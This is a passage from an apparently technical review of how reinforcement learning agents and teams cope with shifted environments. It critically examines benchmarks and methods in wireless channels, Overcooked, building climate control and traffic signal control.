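The test is harder than the phrase "new attributes" implies because it replaces allied units with other types. In one scenario, a team of two farmers, a mammoth and two archers becomes an assassin, three kings and a cannon. The attributes listed as varied in training are health, speed and damage, but the new types also differ in attack range and in how long they must wait between attacks. An archer's range is 27 and a king's is 3.2, so a unit may need to fight in a completely different way. Some of the new teams may also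 be too weak to win often under any policy. Lee and colleagues do not train teams directly with the new units, so the reported win rates can't be converted into retained performance.

Lee and colleagues varied the enemy's skill by changing how often enemies acted at random, from always to 1% of the time, and how readily their ranged units kept their distance. Average win rates were higher than with new units or new terrain. This is consistent with the results for LEICA, because a more skilled enemy in this test follows the same basic plan with fewer mistakes, whereas the enemies in LEICA's test follow different plans.

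### New partners in new environments

All of these tests keep the trained team together, but some systems also have to work with partners they have never met. Changing only the partner or only the environment may not show how a system performs when both change. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* tested agents in new kitchens with unfamiliar partners and found that current methods did not generalise well to the combination.

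*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reported better results when self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself, was run across many generated environments. Agents trained with this method, called CEC, could work with new partners in new environments, even though they had trained only with copies of themselves. The proposed explanation is that varied environments force an agent to learn general ways of cooperating, because habits that suit one layout fail in the next.

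Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that varied environments were not always enough. Their method, CECP, first trains a set of partners by self-play across many environments and saves each one at early, middle and late stages of training. It then trains a new agent with these saved partners across many environments. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's actions.

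In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a small foraging game in which two agents earn a reward by going to the same one of two goals and staying there. They tested every combination of familiar and new goal positions with familiar and new partners. All the methods did well when both were familiar. Ordinary self-play and a method that varied only the partners failed when the goals moved. CEC coped with new goal positions, so testing only those would have missed most of its weakness. It did worse with new partners, and when both changed it scored about half as much as CECP.

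They then tested CECP in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. CECP had the highest average return on the game's five standard layouts when agents from separate training runs worked together. It had never trained on those layouts, while the competing methods designed for a single environment had trained on each of them separately. On 100 further generated layouts, these single-environment methods failed and CECP still outperformed CEC. CECP needs more training, though. Its six partners and the final agent took 3 billion steps each, about 21 billion in total, compared with 3 billion for one agent trained by self-play.

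Zhang and colleagues also recruited 73 people online. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six methods, on one of two layouts. CECP earned the highest average return on both layouts, and the players rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

New environments in these experiments differ only in layout, which is a narrower kind of change than in GSAC. The rules of the game and the effects of actions stay the same. The results therefore support CECP as a way of coping with new kitchens and new partners together, but the experiments don't test a change in dynamics, such as a new packet rate.

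Recognition also appears to work better in CECP than in LEICA's battles. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when it had a skilled partner, who could be expected to fill the other pot, but with a weak partner it took a less efficient route to make sure that at least one soup started cooking. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered returns, but Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the task helps, and that the agent seems to pick up a partner's general skill more than its specific intentions.

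## Sweeps over the size of the shift, and training for the worst case

A sweep shows whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as the target moves away from the training conditions. Experimenters change one parameter in steps, test the same trained team at every value and plot the results as a curve. A held-out test can't show how performance falls because it gives one average over the conditions the experimenters set aside.

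### How to build a sweep

The horizontal axis needs a parameter and a scale, such as the packet probability p from 0 to 1 in the two-user example. Marking the source values on it shows which targets require interpolation and which require extrapolation. To plot retained performance, the experimenters also need the best achievable return at each target. Except in toy examples, that means training a strong policy at every point of the sweep, which takes a lot of compute.

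The table shows a sweep for sources at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last column is for a team that estimates p from ten observed slots and picks the policy that suits its estimate, tossing a coin if exactly half the slots had an arrival.

| p | Position | Best achievable return | "Both send" retains | "One sends" retains | Team that estimates p retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Outside the range | 0.095 | 100% | 53% | 100% |
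| 0.20 | Source | 0.32 | 100% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.35 | Between sources | 0.455 | 100% | 77% | 96% |
| 0.50 | Source | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.65 | Between sources | 0.65 | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.80 | Source | 0.80 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.95 | Outside the range | 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Difficulty does not rise evenly with p. "Both send" loses nothing as p rises from 0.05 to 0.5, then loses 30 percentage points with each further increase of 0.15.

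A test at 0.65 alone would wrongly rank a team that never adapts above the team that estimates p. "One sends" is already optimal there, so a team that always plays it retains 100%. The team that estimates p retains only 95%, because it sometimes chooses the wrong policy after observing only ten slots. Estimating p helps only at targets below 0.5. Plotting a few fixed policies in the same sweep shows where adaptation can help.

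Distance from the sources also predicts difficulty poorly for the adapting team. The team does worst near the threshold of 0.5, scoring about 95% at 0.6 and 0.65, and is almost perfect at 0.05 and 0.95, the only two targets outside the training range. However, this team has the right policy for every p, which a trained network may not.

When environments vary in two parameters, a target can lie within the sources' range on each and still be unlike any source. For example, if the sources pair light traffic with reliable links and heavy traffic with unreliable ones, a target with heavy traffic and reliable links is a new combination.

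### GSAC's two sweeps

Liang and colleagues ran a sweep on each of their benchmarks. In the wireless test, they tried target packet rates of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. They report that GSAC beat the three other methods at every value, with minimal loss of performance "even when the target domain differs significantly from the training domains".

All three targets lie between the source values of 0.5 and 0.8. The targets 0.6 and 0.7 are each 0.1 from the nearest source value, and 0.65 is 0.15 away, so the sweep covers only two sizes of shift, both small. On the two-user channel, "one sends" is the best policy at all three targets and also at 0.8, so a team could pass this sweep by repeating what it learned at 0.8.

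Raw returns could also hide a loss over these targets. On the two-user channel, a team whose return stayed at 0.60 throughout would fall from 100% to 86% of the best return it could achieve.

The description of the setup can also be read in a way that makes the shift larger. In it, each user has its own packet rate, and the source domains come from sampling these rates from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If users in the same source domain had different rates, the average rate in each source would be close to 0.5. On the 5×5 grid, a target in which all 25 users have a rate of 0.65 would then be about three standard deviations busier than a typical source. Each user's rate would be inside the training range, but the total load would be outside it.

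In the traffic test, Liang and colleagues raised or lowered by 20% the number of vehicles that a green signal can release. They report that GSAC again adapted with little loss, while learning from scratch needed substantially more data for comparable results. Without figures for the low, medium and high source levels, readers can't tell whether a 20% change falls outside their range. If the levels were 2, 4 and 6 vehicles, a 20% change from the medium level would give 3.2 or 4.8, well inside the range, but a 20% increase from the high level would give 7.2, which is outside it.

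The wireless sweep therefore supports the claim that GSAC's policies can interpolate, meaning that they keep working at packet rates close to those they trained on. The traffic sweep supports a similar claim about modest changes in flow, but it can't be classed as interpolation or extrapolation. Neither sweep shows how far the target can move before performance drops, because performance didn't drop at any target tested. Extending the wireless sweep to 0.05 and 0.95 would only require changing one number in the simulator and doing more runs.

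### Separate tests inside and outside the training range

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, used a stricter design for single agents. In most of their simulated tasks, two parameters vary, such as the length of a pole and the direction a motor pushes. They drew 20 settings for training, 20 for tests inside the training range and 20 for tests outside it, with no overlap. They trained each method with ten seeds and ran each trained agent ten times per setting, without updating its weights.

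They also classify the tasks by whether an agent needs to adapt at all. In an overlapping task, a single policy that ignores the parameters can do well at every setting. In a non-overlapping task, any policy that ignores them and has no memory falls clearly short of the best possible return in at least one setting. The two-user channel is overlapping if p ranges from 0.5 to 0.95, and non-overlapping if p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Most of the non-overlapping tasks reverse the effect of the motor commands or swap two motors. An agent can't compromise between the two cases by averaging its actions, since a push to the left and a push to the right cancel out.

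| Method | What the agent has to go on | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Nothing about the setting | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concat | The true parameters, as extra inputs | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| DMA*-SH | Its own recent history | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Scores run from 0 to 1. Telling the agent the true parameters made no difference to the average score in the overlapping tasks but raised it by 0.33 in the non-overlapping ones. A study limited to overlapping tasks could have concluded that agents gain nothing from knowing the true parameters.

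DMA*-SH, the researchers' own method, trains a context encoder to help predict the next state. Another network turns the encoder's output into some of the policy's weights. This makes it easier for the policy to reverse its response than if it received the encoder's output as an extra input.

The scores in the table pool all three sets, so the agents had trained on a third of the settings. Benad and colleagues also plot each set separately and report that, in all three, DMA*-SH beat the methods that receive the true parameters. Amago, a recurrent method, was competitive mainly on the training set and the set inside the range, which a single held-out average would have hidden.

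Even in this design, the out-of-range tests of these tasks can go beyond the range of only one parameter, because the other is whether a motor is reversed, which has no values outside its range. The researchers also scale returns by one pair of bounds per task instead of by the best return at each setting, so a low out-of-range score may mean only that the settings there are harder.

### One level of friction, four levels of noise

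In *DADIFF*, a single-agent study, Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) tested shifts in friction and gravity at only one level each, 0.5 on the scale of an existing benchmark, though both would suit a graded sweep. They did include a performance ceiling, which most sweeps lack, by training an ordinary agent, called the oracle, for a million steps in the target environment for each of 16 tasks with simulated robots. The methods under test had a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target, far more than a few trajectories would provide.

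Their own method, also called DADIFF, trains a diffusion model on target transitions and uses it to measure how unusual each source transition would be in the target environment. One version lowers the reward for unusual transitions, much as Eysenbach and colleagues do. The other leaves those transitions out when it updates the agent's value estimates.

Chen and colleagues tested several standard deviations for the random noise added to the robot's actions. They compared the reward version of DADIFF with PAR, an earlier method, on two robots with restricted joints.

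| Noise | Hopper, DADIFF | Hopper, PAR | Walker, DADIFF | Walker, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,582 | 2,623 | 3,390 | 2,943 |
| 0.01 | 2,591 | 2,398 | 2,879 | 2,374 |
| 0.02 | 2,516 | 2,329 | 2,813 | 2,826 |
| 0.03 | 2,574 | 2,406 | 3,177 | 1,614 |

On the hopper, DADIFF lost less than 3% at any noise level, while PAR lost between 8% and 11%. The walker's results are harder to interpret. PAR's return there is 19% below its noiseless value at the first level of noise, 4% below at the second and 45% below at the third. Doubling the noise is unlikely to have helped, so much of this movement probably comes from variation between training runs. With five seeds per point and a standard deviation as high as 1,072, the table can show a large drop at one end but not the shape of the curve in between.

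### Training for the worst case

Instead of measuring how a policy copes with larger shifts, designers can train it for the least favourable one. They first choose an uncertainty set, which contains every environment they want the team to be ready for. The max-min objective is then

max over π of ( min over P in the set of J(π, P) )

where J(π, P) is the expected return of joint policy π in environment P. One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst environment in the set for it.

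Suppose the two users expect p to be 0.55 but allow for an error of up to 0.2, so the set runs from 0.35 to 0.75.

| Joint policy | Lowest return over the set | Return at p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| One sends | 0.350 | 0.550 |
| Both send | 0.375 | 0.495 |
| User 2 sends five sixths of its packets | 0.438 | 0.504 |

Having user 2 send only some of its packets never helped when p was known, but it does help against a whole set of rates, because the mixture earns 0.438 at both ends of the set and the adversary gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The mixture gives up about 8% of the return at the expected rate. At a rate of 0.75, it still earns only 0.438, while a team that knew the rate would earn 0.75.

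How much the users lose by preparing for the worst case depends on the size of the set. If they allow for an error of only 0.05, the set runs from 0.5 to 0.6. "One sends" is then the best policy for every value in the set, so they lose nothing by preparing for the worst case.

### The robust Bellman equation

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, applied worst-case training to cooperative teams. (The first author is Chengrui Qu, not the Guannan Qu of the wireless benchmark.) Their methods learn Q(h, a), the return a team can expect if it takes joint action a after history h and acts as well as possible from then on. The ordinary Bellman equation sets this value equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. The robust version is

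Q(h, a) = r + γ · min over P of E[ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) ]

where P ranges over the allowed distributions of the next history h′, and the expectation E is taken under P.

The minimum is inside the equation, so the adversary chooses again after every history and joint action. This assumption, called rectangularity, makes the equation solvable step by step. It also removes the reason to adapt, because if the adversary can pick a new packet rate in every slot, past arrivals give no information about the next one. GSAC instead assumes that p stays fixed during a run.

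Qu and colleagues use two kinds of set, each with a size ρ between 0 and 1. In the contamination set, the adversary has probability ρ of replacing the outcome with one it chooses. In the total variation set, it can move up to ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst. The methods assume that the worst possible situation has a value of zero. Suppose the next situation is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, and ρ is 0.1. The ordinary average is 7. Contamination reduces it to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The total variation adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the better outcome to the situation worth zero, which reduces the average to 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.0.

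For the contamination set, the robust equation simplifies to

Q(h, a) = r + γ(1 − ρ) · E[ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) ]

with the expectation now under the training environment. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a smaller discount factor. In the building simulation that Qu and colleagues used, one step is five minutes and γ is about 0.997, which makes the team look about a day ahead. With ρ at 0.1, it would look ahead by only about 50 minutes. A team trained this way never practises in a hotter or colder climate. It only gives less weight to the future, and any benefit under a new climate has to come from that.

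The sign of the rewards also makes the assumption doubtful. In the building simulation, every reward is a penalty for energy use or discomfort, so all returns are negative and zero is the best possible value. An adversary that sends the team to a situation worth zero would help it. The assumption can hold only if training first adds a constant to the rewards. Qu and colleagues describe rescaling the returns when they report them, but do not mention shifting the rewards during training.

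### Keeping the agents on one worst case

Once deployed, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own value function. Methods such as QMIX train agents so that these separate choices together form the team's best joint action. Planning for the worst case can break this match, because two agents may prepare for different environments. Qu and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions for each agent, and two possible environments, A and B.

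| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Value in A | Value in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team gets the best worst case, 0.7, if the agents choose the same action. If each agent instead rates its actions by their lowest individual value across A and B, agent 1 chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses action 1, which gives a worst case of 0.6.

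The remedy is for all the agents to prepare for the same environment, the one that is worst for the team at its best robust joint action. The same example suggests that the theorem behind this remedy needs a further condition. A and B are equally bad for a team that plays 1 and 1, so either qualifies as the shared environment. But agents that prepare for A choose 2 and 1, and agents that prepare for B choose 1 and 2. Neither pair reaches 0.7. The remedy works if the agents prepare for an environment that is worst for every joint action at once, in which the four joint actions have values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. A rectangular set always contains such an environment, but the theorem's definition does not require the agents to prepare for it.

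### How large the set should be

Qu and colleagues prove that if the target environment lies in the uncertainty set, the robust value of any joint action is no higher than the best return achievable in the target after taking that action. The standard theory of rectangular uncertainty sets gives a more useful guarantee that the robust policy itself earns at least its robust value in every environment in the set. Both lower bounds apply only if the target is in the set.

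A set large enough to contain the target environment usually contains many others. On the two-user channel, moving from p = 0.8 to p = 0.65 changes the joint distribution of arrivals by a total variation distance of 0.22. A set of that size also includes environments where the two users' packets tend to arrive together, so the policy has to be trained for those too. For buildings, total variation distance can be almost useless for measuring the size of a shift. If the next temperature is certain to be 21.0 degrees in one building and 21.1 in another, the distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible.

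Qu and colleagues trained in one climate and chose ρ by checking the results in two others, although in theory designers would choose it from an estimate of how uncertain the environment is. Their approach needs no data from the final target but needs access to some shifted environments, which the team could also have trained in.

### From Tucson to New York

In the main test, each agent controls the heating or cooling of one zone of a building. It observes its own zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from the sun and the occupants. Qu and colleagues trained the agents for 600 one-day episodes in Tucson, then tested them without further training in Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle and New York, which they list in order of increasing difference from Tucson.

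They report that returns fell as the shift grew and that the robust teams stayed ahead of the ordinary ones. The horizontal axis of this sweep is only a ranking, because they give no distances between climates. It places warm, dry El Paso further from hot, dry Tucson than Honolulu is. They also used Tampa and Honolulu to choose ρ, so only the last three cities were not used for training or for choosing ρ.

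There are figures for two further tests. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are ways of combining the agents' individual values into a team value. Each score is the return plus 9,000, divided by 9,000, so a score of 1 would mean no penalties.

| Method | Tucson, later days (VDN / QMIX / QTRAN) | New York, later days (VDN / QMIX / QTRAN) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.877 / 0.895 / 0.816 | 0.440 / 0.478 / 0.654 |
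| GroupDR | 0.624 / 0.499 / 0.508 | 0.624 / 0.383 / 0.520 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.869 / 0.911 / 0.825 | 0.551 / 0.500 / 0.682 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 / 0.916 / 0.861 | 0.627 / 0.520 / 0.733 |

The total variation version beat ordinary training in all six comparisons. In New York, it reduced the total penalty by a third with VDN, by 23% with QTRAN and by 8% with QMIX. The QMIX difference is smaller than the standard error of either score.

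Qu and colleagues call the Tucson test a seasonal shift because the team trains on days 1 to 200 and is tested on days 400 to 600. If the days are numbered consecutively, the test period covers the same part of the year as days 35 to 235, one year later. The team would then have trained on most of that part of the year, which may be why ordinary training still scored so well.

GroupDR, a rival robust method, trained on the first five climates and prepared for the worst rewards among them. With VDN, it scored 0.624 in both Tucson and New York. Ordinary training lost half its score between the two cities, so GroupDR's curve looks far more robust, but GroupDR scored well below ordinary training in Tucson.

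Two comparisons are missing. A team trained in New York would show how much of the drop comes from the shift and how much from a climate where heating and cooling cost more under any policy. A team trained for a high average over the same five climates would show whether training for the worst case in one city works better than training in several.

In several cases, robust training improved results even in Tucson, the training climate, so ordinary training must have fallen short of the best possible policy there. Qu and colleagues suggest that robust training reduces errors caused by partial observation and decentralised execution. Part of the robust teams' lead in other climates may also come from learning the task better in 600 episodes.

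The researchers also tested the contamination version on a StarCraft battle, where they added random noise to each agent's observation of the enemies' positions. They kept the noise level fixed and varied ρ. The gain in win rate over ordinary training first rose with ρ and then fell. They attribute the drop to excessive caution when the set is too large. Because the test varied the team's training but not the noise, it doesn't show how the best ρ would change with more or less noise.

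### Preparing for the wrong shift

The robust methods in Kim and colleagues' tests against scripted enemies did much worse. M3DDPG trains each agent against worst-case changes, and M3PPO is Kim and colleagues' version of it built on PPO, the algorithm behind MAPPO. The figures are average win rates in percent.

| Method | Seen conditions | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG | 12.6 | 2.7 |
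| M3PPO | 40.1 | 15.3 |
| MAPPO | 61.0 | 34.5 |

Both methods used an uncertainty set of perturbed actions, but the test changed the enemies' strategy. Training on perturbed actions does not give a team practice against an enemy that picks its targets by a new rule, and the max-min guarantee does not cover such an enemy.

The mismatch explains why the robust methods did not help, but not why they made performance so much worse. M3PPO trailed MAPPO by 21 points on its training conditions and by 19 points on unseen ones. Its main problem was therefore learning to win at all, perhaps because the perturbations made training harder. M3DDPG won so few battles in training that its score on unseen conditions is hardly a test of robustness.

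These results do not contradict those of Qu and colleagues, whose sets allow any change in the dynamics up to a given size. Kim and colleagues cite that work but did not compare their method with it. Testing it on the 189 enemy conditions would show whether policies trained with a set that is not tied to one kind of disturbance cope better with a change of strategy.

### Shrinking the set with data

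A team with a few target trajectories can both estimate the domain factor and prepare for the worst case, by using the data to narrow the set of values it prepares for. Suppose the two users observe 20 slots in the target and 13 of them have an arrival. Their estimate of the arrival probability is 0.65, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.95.

The max-min policy for that range has user 2 send 62.5% of its packets. Its lowest return over the range is 0.42, compared with 0.35 for "one sends", the policy a team would play if it trusted its estimate. If p is 0.65, however, the max-min policy returns only 0.53, while "one sends" returns 0.65. After 200 slots with the same share of arrivals, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.75. "One sends" is the best policy everywhere in that range, so the cautious team and the team that trusts its estimate both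 play it.

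## Tests built from real road networks

GSAC's traffic test changed one number on a regular grid, but real streets differ in many ways at once. An intersection in another city may have shorter lanes, a steeper hill, a lower speed limit and more lorries. A city can also have hundreds of similar intersections and a few very odd ones, where failures can be hidden by a good average. Experimenters who use real road networks capture this variety, but they can no longer measure the shift on a single scale or use a formula to calculate the best achievable return.

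### How IntersectionZoo turns city data into domains

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) simulates 16,334 intersections with traffic lights in ten US cities, from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. The task is eco-driving, which means driving to cut emissions, for example by slowing early for a red light instead of stopping at it. Learned policies control some of the vehicles, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The policies choose only acceleration, while fixed rules handle lane changes. Human drivers behind a policy-controlled vehicle have to follow at its pace.

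Lane lengths, lane counts, turn lanes and speed limits come from OpenStreetMap, and gradients from the US Geological Survey. The researchers took average daily traffic from state and city transport departments and converted it to peak and off-peak flows using standard rates. Weather, vehicle ages and fuel types come from federal data. For signal timings, the researchers searched for the best fixed plan at each intersection instead of using recorded timings. They fitted their simulated drivers to a single collection of drone footage, so driving habits apparently don't vary between the simulated cities.

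A domain combines an intersection with a season, a time of day, an engine type and the share of vehicles under control. With five shares between 10% and 100%, each intersection has 80 versions, for about 1.3 million domains in total. A controlled vehicle can observe many of its domain's features, including the number and length of lanes, the speed limit, the signal plan and the temperature. Other features, such as how aggressively people drive, are hidden. Because the visible features are measurements, they remain informative at a new intersection, unlike the one-hot labels of SAC-MTL.

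Users of the benchmark can hold out part of a city, or train in one city and test in another. A split within a city has to put each intersection entirely in training or entirely in testing. If it separated only domains, a policy could be trained and tested on the same streets with only the season changed.

### Standard algorithms on unseen intersections

Jayawardana and colleagues tested four algorithms: PPO, DDPG, MAPPO and a method that lets vehicles share information through a graph network. The algorithms controlled a third of the vehicles. The score for each road leading into an intersection is how much emissions fall compared with simulated human drivers, and it drops to zero if fewer vehicles get through the intersection.

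All four algorithms failed on many roads even when trained and tested in the same city, either Salt Lake City or Atlanta. DDPG failed least often. The researchers then tested the PPO and DDPG policies from Salt Lake City in Atlanta without further training, and both did poorly. Policies trained in Atlanta also failed often there, so the change of city may not be the cause.

Another of their tests, on artificial intersections, points to the same problem. They held out one block of feature combinations for testing. Every value in the block is inside the training range. For example, 400 to 500 vehicles arrive per hour in the block, and training covered 100 to 600. If the seven features are independent and uniform, the block makes up about one in 7,400 of the possible combinations, so training intersections surround the test ones. This should be easy interpolation, yet the human drivers did better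 than the policies in almost all cases. These policies had not learned to drive well anywhere, so their results show little about how a competent policy would cope with a new city.

It is unclear why the training was weak. The researchers used default settings and 5,000 episodes, or about 18 per intersection in Salt Lake City and eight in Atlanta, but they say more training would not have helped. They ran four seeds per algorithm and evaluated the best, so a typical run would probably look worse.

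A score of zero is also hard to interpret. Eco-driving is difficult on short lanes, where a vehicle has little room to adjust its speed, and on some roads human drivers may already perform close to the best achievable level. The researchers did not train policies on single intersections to estimate that level, and none of their experiments tested adaptation.

### Adapting one signal to new traffic

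MetaLight, which Xinshi Zang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts a traffic signal to a new intersection or traffic pattern by fine-tuning. It looks for starting weights θ₀ from which a few updates are enough. In each training scenario, the controller starts at θ₀ and repeatedly applies

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

where L is its prediction error and α is the step size. MetaLight then adjusts θ₀ itself to lower the error that remains after these updates, measured on fresh data. In the original tests, with data from four cities, it learned faster than a controller with ordinary pretraining.

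In *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) tested MetaLight again on a single intersection, so that only the traffic varied. They trained it on 25 traffic patterns and tested it on five others. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

| Test pattern | Main change | MetaLight, adapted | Ordinary policy, not adapted | Policy trained on the pattern |
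|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shares of each turn | 97 | 85 | 79 |
| 2 | Shares of each turn | 96 | 83 | 85 |
| 3 | Shares of each turn | 101 | 106 | 96 |
| 4 | 30% more traffic | 116 | 124 | 110 |
| 5 | 30% more traffic | 153 | 245 | 147 |

Adapting took about two minutes, compared with two hours for training from scratch. In pattern 5, adapting recovered almost all the performance that the unadapted policy lost. In patterns 1 and 2, the unadapted policy did better than MetaLight. The unadapted policy also had different pretraining, which the paper describes inconsistently, so MetaLight's updates may not be the reason it did worse. Running MetaLight without its updates would show whether they were.

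Taschin and colleagues also tried to measure the size of the shift, using the KL divergence to compare the share of vehicles making each turn in testing with the share in training. They report that travel times worsen as this divergence grows. But the shares stay the same when all traffic rises by 30%, so pattern 5 counts as close to training even though the unadapted policy's travel time there was two thirds longer than the retrained policy's. Adding total volume as a second measure would fix this, but shifts could then no longer be ranked in a single order from small to large.

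They repeated the test with recorded counts from an intersection in Orem, Utah, where the afternoon peak has nearly 60% more vehicles than the morning or midday hour. After training on morning traffic, MetaLight had an afternoon travel time of 96 seconds, compared with 102 for the unadapted policy and 87 for the retrained one. After training on midday traffic, the times were 90, 85 and 89 seconds, so the unadapted policy was best.

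These differences may be mostly noise. On the midday pattern, the retrained policy took 82 seconds in one experiment and 62 in the other, although its training should not depend on the source data and the test pattern appears to be the same. That 20-second gap is larger than any difference between methods in the afternoon. It also means that the retrained policy's result can't be used as the best achievable return.

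### Moving controllers between cities

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SelectLight*, tested controllers on whole networks without adapting them. They modelled 28 intersections in the Chinese city of Lianyungang and 28 in the Jiading district of Shanghai, trained controllers on one network and ran them on the other. They also trained at normal demand in Lianyungang and tested at double demand. The losses below are increases in queueing delay compared with the same method trained in the target setting, so they come close to measuring retained performance.

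| Transfer | SelectLight | Next-best learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Lianyungang to Jiading | 8.1% | 16.1% |
| Jiading to Lianyungang | 2.7% | 29.4% |
| Normal to double demand | 9.7% | 26.2% |

SelectLight has less to transfer than competing methods. Every five seconds, an optimiser predicts the next two minutes of traffic and generates up to 25 signal plans for each intersection. The learned policy only picks one of them. In a new city, the optimiser plans for the new streets, so only the policy's way of choosing among plans has to transfer.

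Luo and colleagues also tested an optimiser that has no learned policy and picks the plan with the least predicted delay. In Lianyungang, its queueing delay was 9,886 vehicle-seconds per intersection, compared with 9,720 for SelectLight trained there and about 9,980 for SelectLight trained in Jiading. In Jiading, the optimiser's delay was 10,456, compared with about 11,090 for SelectLight trained in Lianyungang. The learned policy therefore had more delay than the optimiser after a change of city, but at double demand the transferred policy had about 4% less. Each learned controller was trained only once, so another run could reverse the smaller differences.

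*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a policy trained in the city of Qinzhou and moved to Lianyungang. The transferred policy's delay was only 2.4% higher than that of a policy trained in Lianyungang. Here too the learned part is small, setting one coefficient in the max-pressure rule that chooses the signals.

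Controllers trained on artificial grids may perform worse on real road networks. In *LATS* (2026), every method that moved from a uniform 5×5 grid to a network modelled on Monaco lost performance. But a test on a real network isn't always demanding. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller as robust after testing it in a simulation of a real corridor with 5% more and 10% less traffic.

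### Correcting the simulator with target data

A team can also use target data to make its simulator more realistic, then continue training in that simulator. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called JL-GAT. The method needs recordings from the target of each intersection's observations and signal choices, those of its neighbours, and the intersection's next observations, but it doesn't need rewards.

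From these recordings, each intersection trains a forward model f, which predicts its next observation in the target. From simulator data, it trains an inverse model h, which finds the action that would produce a given observation in the simulator:

ô = f(o, a)

â = h(o, a, ô)

Here o and a are the current observations and actions of the intersection and its neighbours, ô is the predicted next observation, and â is the replacement action. During training, the policy chooses its action as usual, but the simulator carries out â instead.

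Suppose ten cars are waiting and the policy gives them a green light. All ten would get through in the simulator, but only six do in the rain. The forward model predicts that four will remain, and the inverse model picks a signal setting that would leave about four cars in the simulator. The policy then learns what its choice would have done in the rain. The correction can only be rough, because there are just eight signal settings and none of them makes cars accelerate more slowly.

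With several intersections, the corrections can interfere with each other, because each is calculated as if the neighbours carry out the actions they chose. This is false if the simulator replaces those actions too. Turnau and colleagues either correct only intersections that aren't neighbours, or correct each action with probability 1/N for N intersections. On their 16-intersection network, the second option replaces about 6% of actions, so most of the training still uses the original dynamics.

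The experiments used one traffic simulator, CityFlow, for training and another, SUMO, in place of the real world, with slower acceleration, weaker braking and delayed starts in SUMO to imitate rain and snow. The table gives average travel times in seconds, and the JL-GAT results are for its 1/N version.

| Network and weather | Training simulator | Target, no correction | Target, JL-GAT | Share of gap closed |
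|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 intersections, rain | 121 | 310 | 263 | 25% |
| 16 intersections, rain | 327 | 486 | 467 | 12% |
| 3 intersections, snow | 121 | 473 | 456 | 5% |
| 16 intersections, snow | 327 | 593 | 566 | 10% |

No policy can close the whole gap, because cars travel more slowly in snow however well the signals work. Training a policy directly in the second simulator would show how much of the gap can be closed, but Turnau and colleagues don't report doing this.

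The reporting also favours the corrected policies. The result for each of six runs comes from the epoch with the lowest travel time in the target, so a method could not score worse than the policy it started from. On the larger network, a centralised version of the correction scored exactly the same as no correction in all six runs, presumably because training never improved on the starting policy. Choosing epochs this way requires repeated tests in the target, and the published algorithm also allows new target recordings in every epoch without a limit, so the results are not evidence about adaptation from a few trajectories.

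In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) did set a limit of 100 target episodes. They compared 18 methods, including JL-GAT, on ten networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China. The target was again SUMO, but they first calibrated the two simulators until the same policy's travel times differed by less than 20 seconds, then introduced one kind of change at a time.

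When the change was in how vehicles drive, no method helped on every network. One such change was rain, which altered acceleration, braking, following distance and several other parameters together. Of the five methods for such changes, four recovered about the same amount, and the original, single-agent form of action correction recovered almost nothing. One of the four estimated five driving parameters from the target episodes, much as GSAC estimates its factor, but this brought no clear advantage over domain randomisation, which used no target data. Estimation did help with other changes. When signals responded late, the methods that predicted the traffic at the moment of the switch recovered far more than those that didn't.

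Al Rafi and colleagues used one seed throughout, so small differences between methods are unreliable. Their budget of episodes would also take a long time to collect on a real road. Each episode covers an hour of traffic, and recording 100 morning peaks would take about five months of weekdays.

### A field trial on Interstate 24

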